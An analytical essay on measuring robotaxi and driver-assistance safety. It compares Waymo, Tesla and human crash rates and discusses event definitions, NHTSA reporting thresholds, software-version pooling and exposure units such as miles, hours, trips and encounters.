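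Simulation can add evidence that road mileage cannot yet provide. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This suggests the software would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. The study can't show how many new deaths the software might cause, because the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had.

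### New versions and new cities

CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles Before We Can Trust the* (2025) reports that the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin has compared Waymo's data to a clinical trial stopped early because the treatment works. But a drug stays the same after its trial, while Waymo keeps changing its software and adding cities. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" on their incident data after major updates. At its mid-2026 pace, Waymo would need about 16 months to drive 275 million miles without a death on a single version.

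Waymo replies that researchers routinely combine data from different versions, and even different manufacturers, when they study technologies such as automatic braking, and that dividing the data makes real effects harder to detect. These are good reasons to use the pooled figure as a record of what has happened so far. Using it to predict the next version's safety also requires assuming that the new software is no more dangerous than the average of the old versions.

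Pooling data across software versions can hide a serious deterioration. Suppose, with invented numbers, that older versions had 0.6 injury crashes per million miles over 250 million miles, and a new version has 1.2 over its first 20 million. The pooled rate is 0.64, only 7% higher than before, although the new version's rate has doubled. Counted separately, the new version's 24 crashes would be a clear warning, because the old rate would have produced 12. Deaths would give no such warning over 20 million miles, since even human drivers average only one every 80 million miles.

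Separate figures also need to be based on enough events. Waymo's early study found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, and the rate for all its miles to June 2026 is 0.67. The difference is weak evidence of a decline in safety, because the early rate came from about three crashes in 7.1 million miles. Its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 1.2, and the mix of cities has changed since then.

Zhao and colleagues make the assumption behind pooling explicit. They use Bayesian inference, which starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. Before road testing, an assessor states a goal for the fatality rate, ε, and the probability, θ, that the engineers have met it. That probability might come from simulation or from checks on a simple backup system that stops the car. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumption consistent with those statements. For driving without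 a death, their result simplifies to

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε)

Here p is the human fatality rate, and 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. If the goal is a car 100 times safer than a human driver, an assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets it needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles lies between the two.

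Prior confidence in a car's safety can increase the number of miles needed to demonstrate it. If 43 people had died, about as many as Kalra and Paddock's method would allow over 5 billion miles, the confident assessor would need 79 billion miles to reach the same conclusion, because that many deaths are hard to reconcile with a car supposedly 100 times safer than a human driver.

For an update, the assessor also has to state the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death:

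| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

Adding the miles together to predict the new version's safety is the same as choosing the first row. The third row requires more driving than the old version needed from the start, because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version met its safety goal and has only a weaker, indirect reason to believe the new one does. The same calculation applies when a company moves unchanged software to a new city.

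Waymo says it tests every major update on the road and in simulation before release. Such tests are a reason for high confidence in a new version, but Waymo doesn't publish a probability that outsiders could put into the formula.

### Dangerous driving without a crash

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, while children were getting on or off. Education Week (2026) reports that the school district used cameras on the buses to document 23 cases. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles to update their software, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Still Has A Problem Stopping For School Buses* (2026) describes another reported case in January, after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation that month.

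A car that passes a stopped school bus and hits nobody adds miles but no crash, so it lowers the crash rate very slightly. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, suggested that a faulty software update might have caused Waymo's cars to do this. If so, the fault did not show up in Waymo's pooled crash rate.

Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman argues that the benefits Waymo hopes to bring do not excuse this behaviour.

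A reader of Koopman's newsletter objected that people commit traffic violations every day, and asked whether rare failures would be acceptable if far fewer people died overall. Koopman replied that society will compare robotaxis with people one incident at a time, even if that isn't best on purely utilitarian grounds. This is a plausible prediction about public opinion, but it doesn't answer the reader's question. If keeping the cars off the road caused more injuries than it prevented, the district's children could be among the injured.

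The 23 cases show a repeated failure with a common cause that Waymo thought it could fix, which is enough to justify a recall without any comparison to human drivers. They don't show that Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers around school buses, because that would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered and how many it passed.

Waymo's cars have also obstructed traffic and emergency crews. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, many stopped and blocked major intersections, according to Zipper. The Verge Today (2026) reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in early March 2026, and that such incidents rarely appear in the data companies must give the federal government. The Standing General Order covers crashes, so the injury count would not include a patient harmed because an ambulance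 arrived late. Waymo points out that its crash figures include collisions in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but those collisions are only part of the harm a stopped car can do.

### Shifting risk between groups

Total road deaths can fall while the risk to some people rises. Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill a passenger but triple pedestrian deaths. The United States had 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022, so tripling them would give about 22,600. If nobody else died, total road deaths would still fall by more than 40%, from about 40,000.

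This is a thought experiment, and Waymo's published data show no sign that the company has made its passengers safer at the expense of pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. Compared with the human benchmark, its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. These reductions are as large as the overall one. However, the figures don't separate children from adults, and they cover only Waymo's cars. Publishing crash rates by group makes it possible to test for this kind of shift in risk.

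### Safety cases

Koopman would instead set a minimum standard for each aspect of safety and require a car to meet all of them, so a good result on one could not make up for failing another. His list includes a crash rate no worse than that of comparable human-driven vehicles, no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users, and no behaviour for which a human driver could lose their licence. He also says deployment should not increase harm per head of population by adding traffic or drawing people away from public transport.

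A developer can bring the evidence for such requirements together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard that the safety organisation UL first published in 2020 and that Koopman helped write, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles. In outline, a developer would:

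1. State the main claim, for example that the car can safely carry passengers in Austin without a driver.
2. Divide it into smaller claims about particular hazards, such as that the car stops for school buses.
3. Give evidence for each claim from simulation, track tests and road driving, and explain why it is sufficient.
4. Decide in advance what would cast doubt on a claim, watch for it after deployment, and revise the argument if it happens.

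Even one illegal pass of a school bus would call into question the claim in the second step of such an argument, and 23 would show that the evidence for it was inadequate, however low the car's injury rate was.

Waymo already has a safety case, and says it uses this and related procedures to decide whether a release is safe enough. The crash data serve as a check after deployment, and Waymo says its crash comparisons are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. Waymo and Koopman therefore agree that a crash rate isn't enough by itself. They disagree about what a company should do when its crash rate is good but it knows its cars are breaking an important traffic law.

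They also differ on the standard a safety case should meet. Waymo's safety case aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". Koopman thinks this is necessary but too weak, because in practice regulators look for specific defects. He imagines a fleet that drives like an average 18-year-old. It might have no identifiable defect to recall, but it could make the roads more dangerous if it replaced more mature drivers. A crash rate would reveal this danger where a search for defects might not, so his own proposal still depends on crash rates.

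Defenders of crash rates can also argue that part of the question is settled. The difference between Waymo and its human benchmark in serious-injury crashes is far too large to be chance. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* relies on an earlier version of this comparison, which put Waymo's rate at about a tenth of the human one. Henry Liu, a University of Michigan engineer, had told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. Six months after Zipper's article, IIHS published a study that found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, though it relied on Waymo's mileage data. Zipper claimed that nobody knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash. That claim is now hard to defend for injury crashes on the city streets where Waymo operates, but it remains reasonable for deaths and for companies that publish too little data.

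Safety cases are also much harder to compare than rates. Two developers may divide the hazards differently, accept different levels of risk and rely on simulators that outsiders cannot examine. Each could present a sound argument, and a reader still couldn't tell whose cars are safer. Waymo's experience also shows that a safety case doesn't guarantee that a car will stop for a school bus. Individual claims are easier to compare than whole cases. If two companies reported how many stopped school buses their cars encountered and how many they passed, a reader could compare them on that hazard without judging either company's full argument.

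## Which events count

These views differ first on which events to count. Tesla counts airbag deployments and sharp changes in speed, Waymo prefers injuries and airbag deployments, IIHS counts police-reportable crashes, and Koopman would also consider dangerous driving that does not lead to a crash.

### From a scrape to a death

The usual event definitions range from mild to severe, and the table gives Waymo's results under each one. The police figure comes from IIHS, and the insurance figure comes from a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo. The rest are from the Waymo hub's figures to March 2026.

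| Event | Waymo's rate ÷ human rate | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact | depends on the human benchmark | – |
| Damage over $1,000 | no comparison | – |
| Police-reported crash | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Insurance claim for property damage | 0.12 | 8.3 |
| Tow-away | no comparison | – |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| Any injury | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| Serious or fatal injury | 0.06 | 16.7 |
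| Death | too few events | – |

One fleet can therefore be 3 times or 17 times better than human drivers, depending on which event is counted. The order of the ladder is only approximate, since injury crashes, for example, are more common than airbag crashes because a sore neck counts as an injury.

The same type of event can also be counted in two ways. Waymo's 82% reduction covers crashes in which an airbag fires in any vehicle. If only airbags in the Waymo car count, the reduction is 95% in Waymo's figures to June 2026. When another driver rear-ends a Waymo car, the airbags that fire are usually in the other driver's car. The Waymo car's own airbags fired in about one in six of its airbag crashes, compared with two in three for human drivers.

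Tesla's telemetry records the restraints in the Tesla itself, so the closest counterpart to its 86% reduction is Waymo's 95%. The two figures still cannot be compared, because Tesla uses a tow-away baseline.

### Why serious injuries fall further than airbag crashes

The gap between 5.6 and 16.7 could reflect small counts, an inaccurate benchmark or a real difference in how the cars crash. Waymo's successive releases help distinguish these explanations. The crash numbers below are calculated from the published reductions, including those in Waymo's figures to September 2025 and its figures to December.

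| Data to | Serious-injury crashes expected | Waymo's crashes | Times fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| December 2025 | 38 | 3 | 12.7 |
| March 2026 | 50 | 3 | 16.7 |
| June 2026 | 58 | 3 | 19.3 |

The multiple nearly doubled in nine months because Waymo's mileage doubled and its crash count stayed at three. One more crash would have lowered the June figure from 19.3 to 14.5, so the exact multiple means little.

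Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole gap. If serious-injury crashes had fallen only as much as airbag crashes, Waymo would have had about 11 by June 2026, and the probability of three or fewer would be below 1%. With the September 2025 data, that probability was about 20%. The main caveat is that some police reports may still be missing.

The benchmark could explain part of the gap. More than half of the 58 expected crashes come from San Francisco, because its human rate is 0.39 per million miles, about four times Phoenix's 0.10. The two cities' airbag benchmarks are much closer, at 1.93 and 1.32. San Francisco's streets may be more dangerous for people on foot, but police in the two states may also classify serious injuries differently. If Phoenix's rate applied in both cities, Waymo's multiple would be about 11, still twice its airbag multiple.

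The types of crash suggest that some of the gap is real. Waymo had 12 airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections, against a benchmark of 241, and no single-vehicle airbag crashes, against a benchmark of 54. About four fifths of its remaining airbag crashes were front-to-rear collisions or secondary crashes (those that follow from an earlier collision). If these tend to be milder than intersection collisions, serious injuries should fall further than airbag deployments.

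### What the Standing General Order makes reportable

Most American crash counts for automated cars start from NHTSA's order, which broadly defines a crash as any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death (NHTSA, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). A car counts as involved even if it touches nothing, as long as someone alleges that its braking or steering contributed. A company may have to report a crash because of a news story or a lawsuit, before it has checked the facts.

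The order then sets different thresholds for automated driving systems and Level 2 assistance:

| Crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | report within five days | report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | report within five days | no report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | monthly report | no report |
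| Less damage, but the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved | monthly report | no report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the car | no report | no report |

NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year on automated driving systems. Of these, 2,615 will be monthly reports of less serious crashes, which makers of Level 2 driver assistance do not have to report. Counting reports would therefore make a robotaxi company look worse than Tesla's FSD even if their cars crashed equally often.

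The 30-second attribution window applies to both kinds of system. In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep it to allow for the handover between car and driver, to allow for "mode confusion", when a driver is unsure whether they or the car is in control, and to keep new reports comparable with earlier ones. The window matters most for Level 2, because a driverless car has nobody on board to take over.

Counts of automated cars' crashes reported before and after the amendment of June 16, 2025 are not directly comparable. Companies previously had to report crashes with any amount of damage, but the amendment set thresholds meant to exclude many cases in which another vehicle hits a stationary car. In the sample that Teoh and colleagues studied, 368 of 736 crashes involved a stationary automated car and were too minor for a police report. Some would still be reportable, since a light bump can break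 an expensive sensor. But if all 368 were excluded, the share of crashes in which the automated car struck the other party would double from 9% to 18%, with no change in anyone's driving.

The number of records also falls because usually only one company now reports each crash. NHTSA publishes the reports from before and after the amendment in separate files.

Waymo responded by dropping its comparison for crashes with any damage or injury, explaining that no human benchmark distinguishes between striking and being struck in the same way (Waymo, 2025). It expects its injury and airbag series to continue unaffected. That is probably right for airbags, but the injury series may miss a few crashes. NHTSA's criteria apparently don't require a company to report a light bump from another car that leaves a passenger with a sore neck but doesn't send them to hospital.

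### Crashes the police never hear about

Human crash data tend to leave out minor collisions that robotaxi data include. A robotaxi company has to report many scrapes, while two drivers who dent each other's bumpers can exchange details and drive away without reporting the crash.

The federal estimates that 60% of property-damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported come from police records, insurance data and a national telephone survey. According to Waymo, this mix of sources makes it hard to calculate a confidence interval, and local rates may differ from the national one. Elsewhere on the same page, Waymo gives the property-damage figure as 69.7%, perhaps a misprint for 59.7%. An analyst correcting for unreported crashes would multiply the police count by 2.5 using the 60% figure, but by 3.3 using 69.7%.

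Even a corrected human count may miss the mildest contacts, which people may not remember when surveyed. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by 1 mph or more. The share ranges from 34% in Austin to 43% in San Francisco. The overall share was 45% in the figures to September 2025, and the amended order probably explains part of the fall. Waymo says that nobody can yet estimate a comparable human figure with much certainty.

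Monitored fleets give some idea of how many crashes the police miss. Cruise's *human ridehail crash rate benchmark* used 5.6 million miles of driving recorded by two university institutes to estimate that ride-hail drivers in San Francisco have 64.9 crashes per million miles. That is 27 times the police-reported rate that IIHS found for the city's drivers. Ride-hail drivers work on busier streets than most people drive on, but much of the gap is probably crashes that nobody reported to the police.

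### Cummings and Waymo's researchers

Missy Cummings and Waymo's researchers have argued over these thresholds. Cummings compared the crashes that robotaxi companies report with human crash rates and found that the robotaxis had higher rates. Waymo's researchers objected that the companies' reports include minor contacts that human crash data leave out.

IIHS's data show how much depends on this. Waymo's driverless cars had 7.45 crashes of any severity per million miles in the IIHS sample. The comparison changes with the human benchmark:

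| Human benchmark | Crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 4.06 | 83% higher |
| Corrected for unreported crashes (60% and 32%) | about 8.4 | 11% lower |
| Corrected with Waymo's other figure (69.7%) | about 10.3 | 27% lower |
| Cruise's estimate for ride-hail drivers | 64.9 | 89% lower |

Waymo's researchers are right that the first comparison is unmatched, but the corrected ones are not reliable enough to prove the opposite. Teoh and colleagues point out that adding unreported crashes to the human side assumes that those crashes resemble the minor ones companies report. Cruise's estimate covers a different group of drivers in one city. For crashes with any damage or injury, the evidence does not show whether Waymo's cars crash more or less often than people, and Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) rightly call the direction of the difference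 "inconclusive".

The definition of an injury has also changed. An early version of the study by Kusano and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, and a later version reported 0.6 for the same 7.1 million miles. The difference is only about one crash, and it probably reflects Waymo's decision to include injuries of unknown severity.

### Tesla's robotaxis and the average driver

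Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, made a similar comparison. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 reported crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000 miles. According to Tesla's safety report, the average driver has one minor collision per 229,000 miles, which would be about 3.5 over the same distance. Dividing 14 by 3.5 gives the claim that the robotaxis crash four times as often as people.

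The two sides count different events. Tesla's reports under the federal order include contacts at walking pace, whereas its baseline counts a minor collision only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h, or 5 mph. Gioino describes five of the robotaxi crashes:

- In two, the car backed into a fixed object at 1 or 2 mph, which is too slow to meet Tesla's threshold.
- In one, it drove into a fixed object at 17 mph, which almost certainly meets it.
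- The other two were a collision with a heavy truck at 4 mph and one with a bus while the Tesla was stationary. Either could fall on either side of the line.

So between one and three of the five would count. If the same share applied to all 14, the robotaxis would have had roughly three to eight qualifying collisions, or 0.8 to 2.4 times the average driver's rate. Five crashes are a weak basis for that estimate, but enough to show that the fourfold figure is unreliable.

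Gioino also reports an eightfold figure, based on a federal estimate of one crash per 500,000 miles, which seems to be the national rate of crashes rather than of crashed vehicles. Using 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles lowers the multiple to about five, before any allowance for unreported crashes.

These corrections don't show that Tesla's record is good. Tesla had safety monitors in its robotaxis until January 2026, and they may have prevented other crashes. Low-speed crashes can also hurt people. Tesla first reported a July 2025 crash at 2 mph as property damage only, but later updated the report to say that someone had gone to hospital.

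Waymo is a better comparison for this count because it reports under the same order. Tesla's 14 crashes are a rate of 17.5 per million miles, with a 95% interval from about 10 to 29. Waymo's rate in the IIHS sample was 7.45, or perhaps 10 without IIHS's exclusions. Nearly all of Tesla's crashes also fall under the amended order, which doesn't require reports of some minor crashes of the kind included in Waymo's total. The data therefore suggest that Tesla's robotaxis crash more often than Waymo's, although the cities differ and Tesla's mileage is an estimate. Tesla redacts its crash narratives, so outsiders cannot sort its crashes by severity as IIHS did with Waymo's.

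### Insurance claims

A crash enters insurance data when someone files a claim, whether or not the police came. Waymo's study with Swiss Re, which covers 25 million driverless miles, found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than among human drivers overall. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. An earlier study of 3.8 million miles had found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims.

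These reductions are larger than IIHS's 68% for police-reportable crashes and the hub's 82% for injury crashes, likely partly because the study's figures depend on fault. The study counts third-party claims, in which someone seeks payment from the insurer of the driver they hold responsible. A driver who runs into the back of a stationary Waymo car has little basis for such a claim, but the crash still counts in the other two figures.

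Waymo's injury data allow a rough check. Front-to-rear collisions are nearly half of its injury crashes, and leaving them out for both Waymo and human drivers raises the reduction from 82% to about 89%, close to the result for bodily-injury claims. The insurance figures mostly leave out crashes that other drivers cause, so they don't show that Waymo's cars are safer than the injury data suggest.

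One advantage of counting claims is that the other party usually decides whether to make one, whether a person or software was driving. But people may be more willing to claim against a large technology company than against a neighbour, which would make Waymo look worse. A company can also pay for minor damage without involving an insurer, which would make it look better.

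## What to divide by

Tesla, Waymo and IIHS all measure exposure in miles, but only Waymo and IIHS try to match the places and roads on both sides of the comparison. Lin and colleagues argue that exposure is part of the claim a comparison makes, rather than a correction to make afterwards. Changing the unit of exposure or the mix of driving can reverse a ranking.

### Miles, hours and trips

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fleet A has 10 crashes while driving 10 million miles over 200,000 hours and 500,000 trips. Fleet B has 6 crashes while driving 4 million miles over 400,000 hours and 1 million trips.

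| Crashes per | Fleet A | Fleet B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Million miles | 1.0 | 1.5 | A |
| 100,000 hours | 5.0 | 1.5 | B |
| 100,000 trips | 2.0 | 0.6 | B |

The ranking reverses because the fleets travel at different speeds. A's cars average 50 mph and B's average 10 mph. A rate per hour is the rate per mile multiplied by the average speed. B has 1.5 times as many crashes per mile, but A covers five times as many miles in an hour, so A has 3.3 times as many crashes per hour. Trips in both fleets last 24 minutes on average, so A also has 3.3 times as many crashes per trip.

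A rate per mile shows how many crashes happen in moving people a given distance, which suits a city that expects robotaxis to replace journeys people already make. A rate per hour shows how often a car crashes while in traffic, which would help an operator decide how many staff to keep on call. A rate per trip gives the chance that a ride ends in a crash.

For a passenger choosing between the fleets for a particular four-mile ride, the rate per mile is more useful than the rate per trip, because the distance is already fixed. B's trips are a fifth as long as A's, which lowers its rate per trip. At each fleet's average rate per mile, the ride has a 4 in a million chance of a crash with A and 6 in a million with B. This comparison still assumes that A's miles, driven at an average of 50 mph, are a good guide to four miles in town.

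Studies of human travel have the same difficulty. *Pedestrian injuries in collisions with pedal cycles*, which covers England, warns that dividing by distance compares long car journeys with much shorter ones on foot or by bicycle. Dividing by time may be fairer, but the data on travel time come mostly from people's memories, so the study calculates rates using both traffic volume and time.

### Aviation's choice of unit

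Airline safety has never had a single agreed unit. In *Measure for Measure*, Barnett (2007) listed nine measures in recent use, which divided by flight hours, departures, passenger-miles, passengers or population. Barnett argued that each relies on assumptions that can be checked. Dividing by hours, for example, assumes that a flight twice as long is twice as dangerous.

Evidence from air travel suggests that the risk of a flight depends little on its length. Of the 15 scheduled US domestic jet flights that had fatal accidents from 1987 to 2006, only one was at cruising altitude when the emergency began. The 15 flights averaged 626 miles, compared with about 750 for all such flights. Flying from Montreal to Vancouver with stops in Toronto and Calgary is therefore about three times as risky as flying nonstop, although the miles and the hours in the air are nearly the same. Only a rate per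 departure, rather than per hour or per mile, reflects this difference.

Barnett's preferred measure is a passenger's risk of death on a randomly chosen flight. Flight Safety Digest's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), which Barnett wrote with Alexander Wang, gives the formula:

Q = V ÷ N

A passenger's risk of being killed on a flight is V divided by N, where N is the number of flights and V is the sum of the shares of passengers killed in each accident. A crash that kills a fifth of those on board adds 0.2 to V. The large US airlines had 15 fatal accidents in 44.7 million domestic flights from 1987 to 1996. V for those accidents was 6.63, so the risk was about 1 in 6.7 million per flight.

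Within one country's airlines, the unit mattered less than the event definition. From 1987 to 2006, the yearly rate of fatal accidents had a correlation with Q of 0.41 per departure and 0.35 per hour. Counting all accidents instead of only fatal ones changed these correlations to −0.18 and −0.13. The unit probably made little difference because the average flight length changed slowly. It would matter much more in a comparison between short-haul and long-haul airlines.

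The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, now divides accidents by departures. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge* gives 2.2 accidents per million departures for 2025. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists hours, miles and departures, so readers can calculate any of the three rates. Its preliminary figures for 2011 show 31 airline accidents, or 0.175 per 100,000 hours and 0.342 per 100,000 departures.

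It is easy to mix up units. The Flight Safety Foundation compared a US fatal accident rate of 0.006 per 100,000 flight hours since 2001 with 0.030 per 100,000 flights for 1983 to 2000. The rate fell by 80% if "flights" was a slip for "flight hours", but only by about 60% if it wasn't, because an average flight lasts about two hours, which makes the later rate about 0.012 per 100,000 flights.

### The same unit on different roads

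No part of a drive accounts for nearly all the risk, as takeoff and landing do in a flight, so no unit suits driving as well as departures suit aviation. Even if everyone agreed on miles, a mile of highway would still differ in risk from a mile of city street. In the next example, also invented, two fleets each drive 200 million miles.

| | Fleet C | Fleet D |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 90 crashes in 180 million miles (0.50 per million) | 10 in 40 million (0.25) |
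| City | 40 in 20 million (2.00) | 240 in 160 million (1.50) |
| Overall | 130 in 200 million (0.65) | 250 in 200 million (1.25) |

Fleet C crashes twice as often as D on highways and a third more often in the city, yet its overall rate is about half of D's. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It happens here because C does 90% of its driving on highways, where both fleets crash less.

The remedy is to apply each fleet's rates to the same mix of roads, much as Waymo does with small areas of a city. With half the miles on each kind of road, C would have 1.25 crashes per million miles and D 0.88. D has the lower crash rate under any shared mix, but C's rate ranges from a third higher than D's to twice as high, depending on the mix. If C were safer on highways and D in the city, the choice of mix would also determine which fleet had the lower rate.

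### Goodall's adjustment of Tesla's Autopilot figures

This correction needs crashes and miles for each kind of road, which Tesla's older quarterly reports did not give. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, filled the gap with data from other studies. Tesla's reports from mid-2018 to early 2021 showed an average of 43% fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot than in manual driving with active safety features. Goodall, of the Virginia Transportation Research Council, adjusted these rates in four steps:

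1. Take the share of freeway miles from an MIT study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways, made up 93% of Autopilot miles and 30% of manual miles.
2. Take the difference in risk from a national study that recorded 3,500 people driving their own cars. They crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off freeways as on them.
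3. Use these numbers to split each of Tesla's rates into a freeway rate and a non-freeway rate.
4. Recombine the two rates with 28% of miles on freeways, the share in the national study.

If r is Tesla's published rate and p is the freeway share, the calculation is:

freeway rate = r ÷ (p + 2.01 × (1 − p))

adjusted rate = freeway rate × (0.28 + 2.01 × 0.72)

In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot had 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles, with a calculated freeway rate of 22.3. Adjusting to the national mix of road types raises its overall rate to 38.6. The manual rate rises only from 48.8 to 49.5, because manual driving was already close to that mix. The adjustment reduces Autopilot's advantage over manual driving from 51% to 22%.

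Goodall's adjustment reduces Autopilot's average advantage over all 11 quarters from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters of 2019 Autopilot comes out worse than manual driving. The adjusted advantage averages about 2% through the end of 2019 and 19% afterwards. Autopilot may have improved, but the pandemic also changed how people drove from early 2020, and Goodall had to apply road shares measured in early 2018 to every quarter.

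Goodall also adjusted for age. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed US drivers. Drivers under 25 crash more than twice as often per mile as the average driver. Matching the national age mix raises Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. The adjustment raises the Autopilot and manual rates alike, so it matters mainly for comparisons with the general public. Goodall did not make such a comparison because Tesla's threshold for counting a crash was too unclear.

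The 10% result is sensitive to the ratio of 2.01, and a ratio of 2.3 would eliminate Autopilot's advantage. Goodall's ratio covers severe and police-reportable crashes, which seemed closest to Tesla's definition, but Tesla said it counted crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed. In the national study, airbag crashes were slightly more common per mile on freeways than elsewhere, and using the ratio for airbag crashes would raise Autopilot's advantage to about 47%. But the study recorded only about nine such crashes, too few for a reliable ratio. Goodall's work shows that road type could explain most of the 43%, but it doesn't establish that the real advantage was 10%.

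Even on the same kind of road, driving with Autopilot differs from driving without it. Goodall notes that drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, both of which are riskier than staying in a lane.

### Counting encounters

Road type is a rough substitute for what a car meets along the way. Elvik (2014), in *Towards a general theory of the relationship between exposure and risk*, proposed counting those events directly. An event is anything limited in time and space that demands a road user's attention and could become an accident, such as two vehicles reaching an intersection together. *Some implications of an event-based definition of exposure* (2015) treats each event as a trial, like the toss of a coin, and risk as the share of trials that end in an accident. The idea is older. The Federal Highway Administration cites a 1982 definition in which a trial could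 be a single street crossing.

With encounters counted, a crash rate splits into two parts:

crashes per mile = sum over all kinds of encounter (encounters per mile × crashes per encounter)

Encounters per mile depend mostly on the route, and crashes per encounter mostly on the driving. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) similarly estimates exposure for automated cars as the expected number of times per hour that a car will meet a given kind of situation. It bases the estimate on recorded driving, ideally under the same conditions in which the system will operate.

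One obvious alternative to miles is the number of intersections crossed. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) found that 73% of the crashes in its sample of California test reports happened at intersections. For 2015 to 2019, it gives rates of 15 crashes per million test miles for Waymo and 67 for Cruise, both with safety drivers who could intervene. Cruise tested in San Francisco, and if its cars crossed four or five times as many intersections per mile as Waymo's, the streets could explain most of the gap. Outsiders cannot check this because California's mileage reports did not count crossings.

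Aurora's apparent improvement between its two disengagement reports depended heavily on the unit. Its rate per mile barely changed, but its cars encountered so many more vehicles and pedestrians in the second reporting period that disengagements fell by about 70% per vehicle encountered and 90% per pedestrian encountered. Many of the disengagements may have had nothing to do with pedestrians, so the 90% drop could be misleading.

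*Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (Paz, Lai and colleagues, 2020) reports on an automated mail cart that drove 90 km on the campus of the University of California, San Diego. The cart averaged 380 metres, or 106 seconds, between interventions. When students returned in the fall, the distance between interventions dropped by 32% but the time by only 26%, because the cart was also moving more slowly. A map of the interventions showed clusters at intersections, at construction sites and beside a row of bollards that left about 11 cm of clearance on each side. For interventions at the bollards, the natural denominator is the number of times the cart passed between them.

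Such counts are rare because they require continuous sensor recordings, which companies have for their own cars but nobody has for ordinary drivers. Publishers would also have to agree on what counts as meeting a pedestrian, including how close the person must be. Even simpler measures are often missing. *Needs for International Benchmarking of Road Safety Management* concludes that reliable exposure data are often unavailable in research on human road accidents.

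Dividing by potential accidents can also remove important causes of accidents from the result, as Bjørnskau and Ingebrigtsen (2015) warn, although they accept that potential accidents are in theory the best measure of exposure. Suppose a robotaxi brakes needlessly and so creates twice as many close encounters with the cars behind it. If it is hit twice as often, its crash rate per encounter stays the same, even though its driving caused the extra crashes. Likewise, if a company routes its cars around dangerous intersections, the rate per encounter would not reflect the crashes this avoids. Encounter rates are therefore most useful when they are reported alongside rates per mile and count only encounters that the car did not create, such as intersections on a fixed route.

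### Estimated and borrowed mileage

Outsiders often lack even the miles and have to estimate them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* counts 648 Waymo crashes in four cities from June 2025 to April 2026 and estimates about 116 million miles from the company's announcements. That is 5.6 crashes per million miles. If the mileage was anywhere from 100 million to 130 million, as the study allows, the same count gives 5.0 to 6.5. (The study's own range, 4.8 to 6.3, is slightly lower than its crash count implies.)

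The estimates for individual cities are less reliable. The study divides the miles according to each city's share of Waymo's rider-only driving through December 2025, which implies 10.2 crashes per million miles in Austin and 2.9 in Phoenix. But Waymo had barely started in Austin before 2025, so Austin's share of recent driving was larger than its share of the total. Subtracting the miles through December 2024, as reported in IIHS's study, gives Austin about 8% of the 2025 miles instead of 6%, and Phoenix a third instead of 40%. With those shares, Austin's crash rate is about 2.2 times Phoenix's instead of 3.5 times.

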